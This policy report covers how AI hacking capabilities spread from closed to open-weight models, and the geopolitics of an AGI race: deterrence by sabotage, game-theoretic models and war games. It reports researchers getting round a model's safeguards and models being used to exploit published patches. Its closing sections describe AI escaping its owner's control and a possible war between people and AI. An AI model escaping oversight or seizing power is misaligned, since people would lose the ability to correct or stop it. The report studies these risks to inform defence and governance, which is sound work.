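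AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes it as the second model to do so.

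*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by late July four publicly released closed models had finished the attack. Kimi K3 had also finished it, days before the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish its weights. A second developer therefore had the capability within weeks of the first, and an open-weight developer had it in about three months.

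The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon 49 months after the United States, while GPT-5.5 came only a few weeks after Mythos Preview. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima, but OpenAI must have been training GPT-5.5 well before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The gap of a few weeks therefore shows how close the two companies already were, and is not a measure of how long it takes to catch up from far behind. Both companies also answer to the same government, whereas the Soviet Union was the United States' main rival.

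Nuclear and AI tests also prove different things. A nuclear explosion proves that a weapon can destroy a city. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, has no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, and contains a deliberate route for the attacker. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. It is unclear whether a company that owns such a model has anything comparable to a nuclear weapon.

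The interval also depends on what counts as having the capability. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The security company Irregular found a similar sequence on different hacking problems. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, closed models solved some problems in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed in the summer. Irregular thinks the closed models' remaining advantage lies less in knowledge of hacking than in keeping a long operation on course.

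### How far open-weight models trail

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability. In May 2026 it estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points. It had earlier estimated a gap of three months, or about 7 points.

The gap between open-weight and closed models can be measured in months or in points on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, nearly 7 points higher. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap, so a difference of a month or two between estimates of the lag may mean little.

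AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking as of July 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (or Z.ai), matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On another test, "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse on that test than a closed model seven months older that had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new, so V4-Pro's lag there was more than seven months.

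It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, which suggests it is shrinking. But *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later Epoch AI estimate by Barry, puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for working out how to assemble furniture from photographs.

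The tests can err in both directions. AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Developers may also train their models on problems like those in public tests, which would make the models look better than they are at real work.

All these estimates give the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models match, not the time open-weight models will take to match today's best closed models. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Open-weight models can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) notes that the best closed model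 by then scored 60. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing exploits, against about 76% for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 of the 41 problems, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

GLM-5.3 is the best evidence so far on whether open-weight models can repeat the April jump. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Barry's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag suggests otherwise, because it puts GLM-5.3, announced in August, level with the leading models of January or February, before Mythos Preview was public. Both claims may be true, since a model can be very good at building exploits and weaker at the other skills in Epoch AI's index. Anthropic competes with Zhipu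 AI and has a commercial interest in showing that a rival's free model is dangerous.

### What makes capabilities spread

The cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability falls quickly, but estimates of how quickly differ a great deal. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, collects several of them. They imply these reductions over five years:

| Estimate | Reduction over five years |
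|---|---|
| Computation for image recognition halves every 16 months (2012 to 2019) | 13-fold |
| Computation for language models halves every 8.4 months | 140-fold |
| The same estimate at the slow end of its range (13 months) | 25-fold |
| The same estimate at the fast end of its range (5.3 months) | 2,600-fold |
| Cost in money of training any given model | 1,000-fold |

The last row is a forecast from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Training costs can fall faster than the computation needed because chips also get cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, the 140-fold reduction would become about 560-fold. At the slowest rate in the table, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $7 million five years later, which a medium-sized company could afford. At the 1,000-fold rate, it would cost $100,000, which is within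 reach of a small group. All these figures date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody knows whether the trends will continue.

Published methods account for part of the decline. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, so later developers did not have to discover it. Developers can also train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Kembery gives the example of Microsoft's small Phi models, which matched or beat models about twice their size after training partly on textbook-style questions that GPT-3.5 had written.

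American companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models (training new models on their answers) without permission. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on exploits. That is plausible, because closed models refuse many hacking requests, so their answers would contain few examples of the skill to copy.

Copying a model's weights avoids the cost of training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Forkast, 2026). Stored compactly at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in about three hours. A thief inside a developer's network could copy secret weights just as quickly. In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted the weights online about a week later.

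### Why wider access can leave the leaders ahead

Better efficiency lets more people afford a given AI capability, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the *access effect*. It also has a *performance effect*, in that developers who already have the most computing power can use the better efficiency to build more capable models.

Suppose a leading developer has 1,000 units of computing power, a small one has 10, and a dangerous capability takes 1,000 units to train. The small developer can build that capability once training is 100 times as efficient. That takes about four and a half years if efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, and almost nine if it doubles every 16 months. By then the leader's 1,000 units do what 100,000 would have done at the start, so the leader still has 100 times as much effective computing power as the small developer.

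In practice, most users wait months instead of years, because a large developer trains the model and releases the weights. How fast capabilities spread therefore depends more on whether a few well-funded companies publish their weights than on the falling cost of training. If those companies stopped, access would still widen, but more slowly.

### What slows the spread

Chips are the main physical obstacle to the spread of dangerous AI capabilities. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, which is hard to hide, and a few companies make most of the necessary chips. Kembery argues that rules based on computing power work less well as capable models get smaller. Running a large model is also harder than downloading it. For example, Kimi K3's weights are far too big for a home computer's graphics card, although people can rent suitable machines.

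The cost of running a model is only a weak barrier to hacking. In AISI's tests, a long attempt at the hacking test "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with either of two leading closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro was also by far the weakest on that test.

Developers can also slow the spread by how they release a model. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Within weeks, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale. The public version had safeguards, which government testers had switched off for their own measurements. Anthropic's restricted release therefore delayed public access to a similar model only briefly, and the remaining protection came largely from OpenAI's safeguards.

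Z.ai's delay was much shorter. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August the company postponed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to get around the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Stronger safeguards might not have helped for long, since CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent them. Delaying publication gives defenders time, but nobody can recall copies of the weights once they are published.

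### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner proposes preparing during what she calls an *adaptation buffer*, the time between when people know a dangerous capability is coming and when it becomes widely available. Defenders could use it to repair software, train the operators of power and water systems and plan how to recover from an attack. For biological threats, they could tighten screening of DNA orders, improve disease monitoring and stockpile protective equipment.

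Toner's argument is partly a reply to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes keeping dangerous AI from malicious actors indefinitely. She asks readers to imagine that making a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Governments could at first watch a few mines and factories, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks controls on a fixed AI capability would become more intrusive and less effective in the same way. Controls on the most advanced models are more realistic, because building those still takes an enormous number of chips.

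Defenders have more time to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads if developers keep it private for longer or researchers predict it earlier. Suppose a capability first appears in April and reaches open-weight models in September. Defenders would have five months to prepare if they learned of it in April, and eight if researchers had predicted it in January.

Toner supports limited delays, so she disagrees with *Superintelligence Strategy* less than the title of her essay suggests. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly presents adaptation as a complement to restricting capabilities. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University is more hostile to restrictions, calling nonproliferation "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. But defences that depend on thousands of organisations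 can fail when some of them don't act, as happened in 2017 at English hospitals that had not installed a software fix.

The most serious objection to relying on buffers is that they may be too short, and Toner grants this. If someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, there would be hardly any buffer. Several threats might also arrive together. Biological defences look especially slow. The latest revision of the American DNA screening rules will take 29 months from the president's order to full effect, far longer than a lag of four to seven months.

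### How defenders used the 2026 buffer

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to create such a buffer. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to trusted defenders to search important software for flaws. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 arrived, about five months after Mythos Preview.

Finding a flaw makes software safer only once someone writes a fix and users install it, so the number of flaws found does not measure how much safer the software became. Suppose defenders found a flaw on the first day of a 150-day buffer and the software's maker took 60 days to release a fix. If users then updated half of the remaining vulnerable computers every 30 days, about 12% would still be vulnerable when the buffer ended. If the fix took 120 days, half would still be vulnerable. There is no public count of how many of the 10,000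 flaws had fixes on most machines by September, and no way to know how many defenders would have found without the model.

A fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that an open-weight model could turn a browser's published security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Although open-weight models trail the leading models by months, defenders may therefore have much less time than that to deal with an individual flaw. Software makers could regain some of this time by withholding the details of a fix until users can install it, though this is difficult for projects that develop their code in public.

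In October 2026 developers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that some people called the month "Black October". Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats it as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also thinks the strain on emergency responders may show that the system is working, since more people are trying to repair the internet. A surge in disclosures could mean that either defenders or attackers are finding old flaws faster. To tell which, researchers would need to count the flaws that attackers used before a fix was available, and those they used afterwards against people who had not installed it.

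### Spread below the frontier

While completing "The Last Ones" was becoming common, closed models were succeeding on harder tests. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an AISI test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern protections and no planted route for an attacker. In results published on 1 December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

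The test was easier than an attack on a well-run company. Nobody was watching the network, AISI had switched off an important Windows protection, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Help Net Security reports results only for OpenAI's models, so we cannot tell from them whether another developer had reached the same level. Even without any spread, costs can fall quickly. The typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

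Control may therefore be dispersing and concentrating at the same time. Any given capability becomes available to more people over time, while the rising cost of training the best models limits how many developers can compete for the lead. The evidence for dispersal is stronger, since several companies matched Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" within months. Which trend matters more depends on the danger, because attacking a poorly defended hospital takes only a certain level of skill, however good the best models are, whereas a company or government would need to stay well ahead of everyone else to overpower them.

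Because leading developers keep advancing, a new dangerous capability may begin to spread before the previous one has finished spreading. If a new capability appeared every four months and each took six months to reach open-weight models, one or two would be spreading at any time. Defenders would have to prepare for the next capability while still repairing the damage from the last.

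## Studies and war games on shifts in control of advanced AI

Burdette and Demelash compare two reasons a government could attack over artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. A government that sees a rival close to AGI could attack before the rival has it, or a government that already has AGI could attack to stop others from catching up.

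### Preventive attack on an AI project

RAND published the final version of the working paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Like the working paper, it examines three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely, but that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent one. The final version compares preventive attacks rather than preventive wars, so the finding now also covers limited strikes.

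Four variables determine the pressure to attack, according to passages from the published paper quoted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*). They are the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well force would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands that a stronger rival might make, which are similar to the bad peace that declining states fear in Fearon's account. The pressure is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages quickly and permanently. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up.

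Most of these variables are beliefs. Clark sees this as a dilemma, because advisers who persuade a president that AGI will transform the world may also make him more willing to fight over it.

The difference between preserving a monopoly on AGI and preventing one may lie in what leaders know. Before AGI exists, they can't be sure how much power it will bring or when. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("geopolitical risks in a race to artificial general intelligence"), this uncertainty could increase the pressure to act but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks. A state that already has AGI has seen what it can do and knows what it would lose by sharing it. It may also be strong enough to win a conflict with fewer losses. But a state that strong might be able to hold its rivals back without violence, for example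 by buying up the supply of chips.

Burdette and three colleagues also judge the risk to be low, stating in their article's title that AI probably won't cause the next big war. According to RAND's summary, they consider six ways AI could cause one, including preventive war and new opportunities for aggression. These are expert judgements about something that has not happened yet, so there is no record to check the word "unlikely" against.

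### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks), its rivals would sabotage the project. Each state expects this, so none should make the bid.

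*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, breaks the deterrence argument for a project in the United States into three steps. China expects an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, it threatens or carries out sabotage to prevent this, and the United States backs down to avoid a world war. If, for illustration, each step has a 70% chance of holding once the previous ones have, there is about a 34% chance that all three hold. There is also about a 15% chance that China threatens or carries out sabotage and the United States does not back down, which could lead to a world war.

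IAPS also separates what Hendrycks and colleagues predict from what they recommend. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will behave this way by default, and they recommend strengthening the arrangement so that the United States and China advance slowly together. Someone could accept the prediction and still think it describes a dangerous world.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in that nuclear retaliation follows an attack and the attacker can be almost certain it will be devastating, whereas sabotage has to come before the project has harmed anyone and may not work. A forum post, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that this uncertainty encourages governments to take the risk. The saboteur must also estimate how close the project is to success, and such estimates can be badly wrong, as they were before the invasion of Iraq.

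In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr examined the proposal and its nuclear analogy soon after it appeared. Michael Mazarr has since offered an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He would rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience rather than have great powers enforce controls on AI by threatening to attack each other.

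In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack on an AI project into familiar types. A state can protect its data centres so that an attack looks likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals something better than attacking, such as shared technology. Threats of retaliation work badly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish.

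Protecting AI projects from sabotage makes it harder to deter them by threatening sabotage. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, in case AGI turns out to depend on a few enormous ones. But Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring bids for dominance with the threat of sabotage, which would not work if every project could survive it. The building work could also be dangerous, because a country that starts moving its computers underground gives its rivals a deadline for sabotaging them, much as an unfinished nuclear programme does.

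### How much power AGI would bring

Both the fear of attack and the hope of deterrence depend on the assumption that AGI would greatly shift power. At the extreme, it would give its owner a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Since several of those rivals have nuclear weapons, domination by force would require a way to disarm them. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could provide one by making it practical to destroy almost all of an enemy's missile silos, mobile launchers and submarines simultaneously.

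Fearon, whose work on commitment problems underlies much of this debate, thinks neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect missile defence is likely. In his essay for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he notes that nobody could test such a complicated operation under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead.

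Arithmetic partly supports Fearon's case. If a country has 200 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 13%. Even at 99.9%, there is an 18% chance that at least one launcher survives. These figures assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. But one flaw in a shared command network could disable all 200, and one good decoy could save most of them. Fearon's case is therefore weaker if the attacker targets the system that sends the launch order.

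If Fearon is right, a state that falls behind in AI can still count on not being invaded. Its rival might become far richer and win most disputes, but the state's losses would be limited, which would limit its motive for a preventive attack. Fearon worries more about the spread of AGI, because it could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn a society against itself.

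Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks a rival is about to find all its submarines has the same reason to attack as one that is right. Officials in Beijing and Washington would then have to believe Fearon's argument, which they cannot test either.

### Whether a faster transition is safer

Sarah Kreps, in the opening essay of the same volume, argues that the most dangerous period comes before AGI arrives, when nobody can tell how far anyone else has got. She assumes it could last another 15 to 30 years. States that cannot judge a rival's progress assume the worst, and she cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 as examples. A faster transition would shorten the period of doubt, as long as governments could see signs of progress such as test results and the scale of training.

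Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, because governments could use it to forecast how an opponent would interpret a blockade or a new sanction. Countries would keep their own systems but agree on common methods for running such simulations, to make their forecasts more alike. She acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may be at a disadvantage, and that leaders might trust a wrong forecast.

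Her proposal depends on the yearly risk staying about the same when development speeds up. Twenty years at 1% a year carry a total risk of about 18%. If development goes four times as fast but the yearly risk rises to 4%, the total over five years is still about 18%. In Powell's model, a sudden shift in power is more likely to cause war than a slow one, which is a reason to expect such a rise. Her Cold War example is also less clear than it looks, since Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba largely because he knew how far behind the Soviet Union was.

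Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed is the main danger. He points out that companies now often give outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier some held finished models back for many months. He admits that better-established procedures explain part of this change. Three leading developers state in their policies that they may relax safeguards if competitors do. Brundage's timetable also differs greatly from Kreps's. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people, which would leave hardly any long period of doubt to shorten.

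Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list three dangers of racing: a rival may win, the race may start a war, or everyone may lose control of the AI. On war, they expect a race to leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and they fear that a weaker nuclear state might let AI make launch decisions. The Soviet Union's partly automatic retaliation system is a partial precedent. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had broken into its computers, so both could believe they had a good chance of winning.

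Rendall and colleagues do not think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. In the United States, a commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, and President Trump describes AI as a contest that the country is leading. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to put safety first, alone if necessary, and to avoid provoking an unnecessary race. China could change its mind, or could be hiding a programme. But if Rendall and colleagues are right about Chinese policy, an American crash programme would create much of the competition that its supporters use to justify it.

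### A model of the race with two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a single choice by each of two countries between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into safety. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. Their chances are equal if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents disasters such as misuse, war or loss of control.

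A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and pays *c*. With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 30%, the gain is 16. These invented values give the following payoffs:

| Choices | Payoffs if *c* is 10 | Payoffs if *c* is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 46 for that country, 14 for the other |
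| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 50 instead of 60. When *c* is 30, neither wants to accelerate first, but a country that expects the other to accelerate still does better to join in. It should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 53% likely to do the same (the gain of 16 divided by *c*). Stopping a race therefore requires both fear of disaster and some way for each side to see what the other is doing.

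A better outcome for the loser also makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. If the second country received 60 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating alone would fall to 8, and restraint would become stable even with *c* at 10. The rapid spread of AI between developers could have this effect, because there is less reason to rush for a lead that lasts only a few months.

Abraham and colleagues then let the race run for many rounds, with AGI having the same chance of arriving in each. Countries now also care about what they earn while they wait. Suppose *c* is 10 and each country sticks to one pace. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable when steady development earns at least 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. At a 50% chance, it has to earn at least 6 more. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the chance might rise as knowledge accumulates, in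 which case an agreement could hold for years and fail shortly before AGI arrives.

The model leaves out attacks and gives both countries the same information and stakes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) lets the United States and China sabotage each other. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from a breakthrough, repeated rounds, and the option of striking first, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and spread.

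In both models, therefore, restraint makes sense only when the shared danger is large. Repetition can support cooperation in the RAND study by Abraham and colleagues but makes matters worse in Root's, so a government should not rely on time alone to calm the rivalry. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make actual sabotage rare, but in Root's first model both sides sabotage each other as normal policy.

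### The rideout strategy and the exercises

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) look for a policy that does not depend on who wins the race to AGI. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against new weapons that a rival might develop with AI. The idea is based on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry by ensuring that each superpower could survive an attack and still respond.

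The two-period model of preventive war shows why this might work. In that model, the declining side attacked because its chance of winning would otherwise fall from 80% to 50%. If better defences kept the later chance at 65%, it would wait, because peace would be worth up to 1.55 and attacking would be worth 1.5. But nobody knows what to prepare for, because the weapons that AGI might produce don't exist yet. Submarines, by contrast, solved a problem that planners already understood.

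War games put people in the position of the governments in these models. *Intelligence Rising* is a board game in which teams usually play China, the United States and two AI companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game takes four to five hours, and the game's creators find that people learn more from playing in person than online. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises resemble a meeting of officials. Someone playing the national security adviser leads participants through a scenario that is both an immediate crisis and a sign of larger changes to come. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of these exercises that used a scenario called Two Moonshots.

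Such exercises can reveal practical gaps, such as nobody knowing who has the authority to shut down a data centre. They can also bring out options that a model with two choices omits. They provide little evidence of how often real leaders would choose war, partly because players know that nobody will die. If four groups out of six decided on sabotage, the true rate among similar groups could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%, and all six would have read the same scenario. The designers also decide in advance how powerful the AI is, which is what Fearon and his opponents disagree about.

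### Where control might settle

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND, describes eight possible futures with AGI, some with centralised development and others without. In one of them, "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China (RAND, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, 2025). Most proposals for controlling advanced AI aim at one of four arrangements: a single dominant project, a joint international one, a few balanced rivals, or wide access.

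An AI project with no close competitor can stop and test without being overtaken. It has only one set of weights to guard, and it might be able to prevent others from building something more dangerous. But the rest of the world would depend on the good intentions and competence of whoever ran it, and nobody else would be strong enough to correct a mistake. A dominant project is also the arrangement most likely to provoke an attack, because rivals would see themselves falling further behind. If a government merged its companies into one project, the target would be easier to find.

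The project's own leaders could also be a threat. People who seize power have usually needed soldiers and officials to obey them. In August 1991 the Soviet officials who detained Gorbachev failed partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that need for any small group that secretly controlled it, whether in a president's office or in a company. The risk would be highest early on, when few people had access to the new system and outsiders did not yet know what it could do. Letting courts, legislators and several separate teams see how the project used its AI would reduce the risk, but every extra person with access could leak the weights.

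If the members of a joint international project shared the benefits equally, *A* and *B* in the model by Abraham and colleagues would be the same, and nobody would gain by accelerating. Such a project could also remove the fear of an enemy's monopoly. It would need strong inspections to catch members running secret projects. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that inspections can do this, because military and civilian AI are often the same and inspectors would have to see both military and commercial secrets. Kreps considers an AGI under United Nations control politically and technically implausible.

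Founding a joint project would revive the dispute between Baruch and Gromyko. Either the leading country would have to give up its lead before it could be sure others had stopped, or the others would have to stop while it still had the lead. A break-up would be worse than under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, because members who copied the weights before leaving would each have the complete system, not just a share of the plants. RAND researchers who studied US–China relations think even limited cooperation would leave both countries better off, but warn that it will take deliberate diplomacy (RAND).

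Having a few balanced rivals requires the least change, since several companies in two countries are already close together. No single project could dominate the others, and a group that seized control of one would still face opposition from the rest. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance with special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems and exclude those who stayed out.

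The main objection is that the balance between rival projects might not last. If AI doubles its developers' capability every year, a rival three months behind has 84% of the leader's capability. If AI starts to speed up its own development and capability doubles every month, the same three-month lag leaves the rival with 12.5%, even though the number of projects hasn't changed. Competition also gives every developer a reason to test less, and each rival project has its own insiders who might try to seize power.

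If very many people have powerful AI, no small group can easily keep everyone else from using it, and defenders everywhere can use it to repair their own systems. But people who would misuse it have it too. The transition is most dangerous if the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability is first developed and when it becomes widely available, is too short to prepare defenses, as it could be for biological threats. Wide access to models also would not stop whoever has the most chips from dominating, since a thousand people who each run a model on one machine cannot match a company that runs a million copies.

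These arrangements can coexist, with wide access to older models and only a few holders of the newest. A government choosing among them should compare how each would come about as well as how it would work once in place. For example, a single project could be the safest place to test a dangerous system but still be the wrong choice if rivals would fight to stop it.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

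Much of this argument borrows from nuclear history, where events were clearer than they are likely to be with AI. When a country tests a nuclear weapon, other countries learn that it has one. AGI has no agreed test, and researchers still disagree about what the term means. Kreps notes that much of the progress in AI is hidden in data, private code and computing clusters. Outsiders can track some of the work through chip purchases and electricity use, but a large data centre looks the same whether its owner is training a superintelligence or serving ordinary customers. A rival that relies on such signs could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

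AI is also easier to copy. Bombing an enrichment plant destroys something that takes years to replace, but an AI developer can keep spare copies of its weights elsewhere. An attack on a data centre would therefore destroy computing power but perhaps not the capability, so it might delay the developer only briefly. A government that can steal a model also has less reason to bomb its developer, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

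Private companies have never held nuclear weapons, but they own most of the leading AI models. A company can't sign a treaty, and foreign governments may not know whether it acts for itself or for its country. Kreps fears that a commercial decision could cause an international crisis that no government intended. If a government took over its AI companies to prevent this, fewer actors would control the models, and rivals might see the takeover as the start of a bid for dominance.

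Advanced AI differs most from nuclear weapons in that it could have aims of its own. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system might escape its owner's control and become the dominant power. Counting the actors that hold such systems would then be misleading, because the state that appeared to have won could not use what it had built. Deterrence between governments would not help either, since none of them could order the system to stop.

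Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model of war to conflict between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities. He expects both of Fearon's main causes of war, information problems and commitment problems, to be especially strong. People find it hard to measure what an AI system can do or to understand how it works, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same information. Two hostile governments, by contrast, have at least dealt with each other before, and each knows roughly what the other stands to lose.
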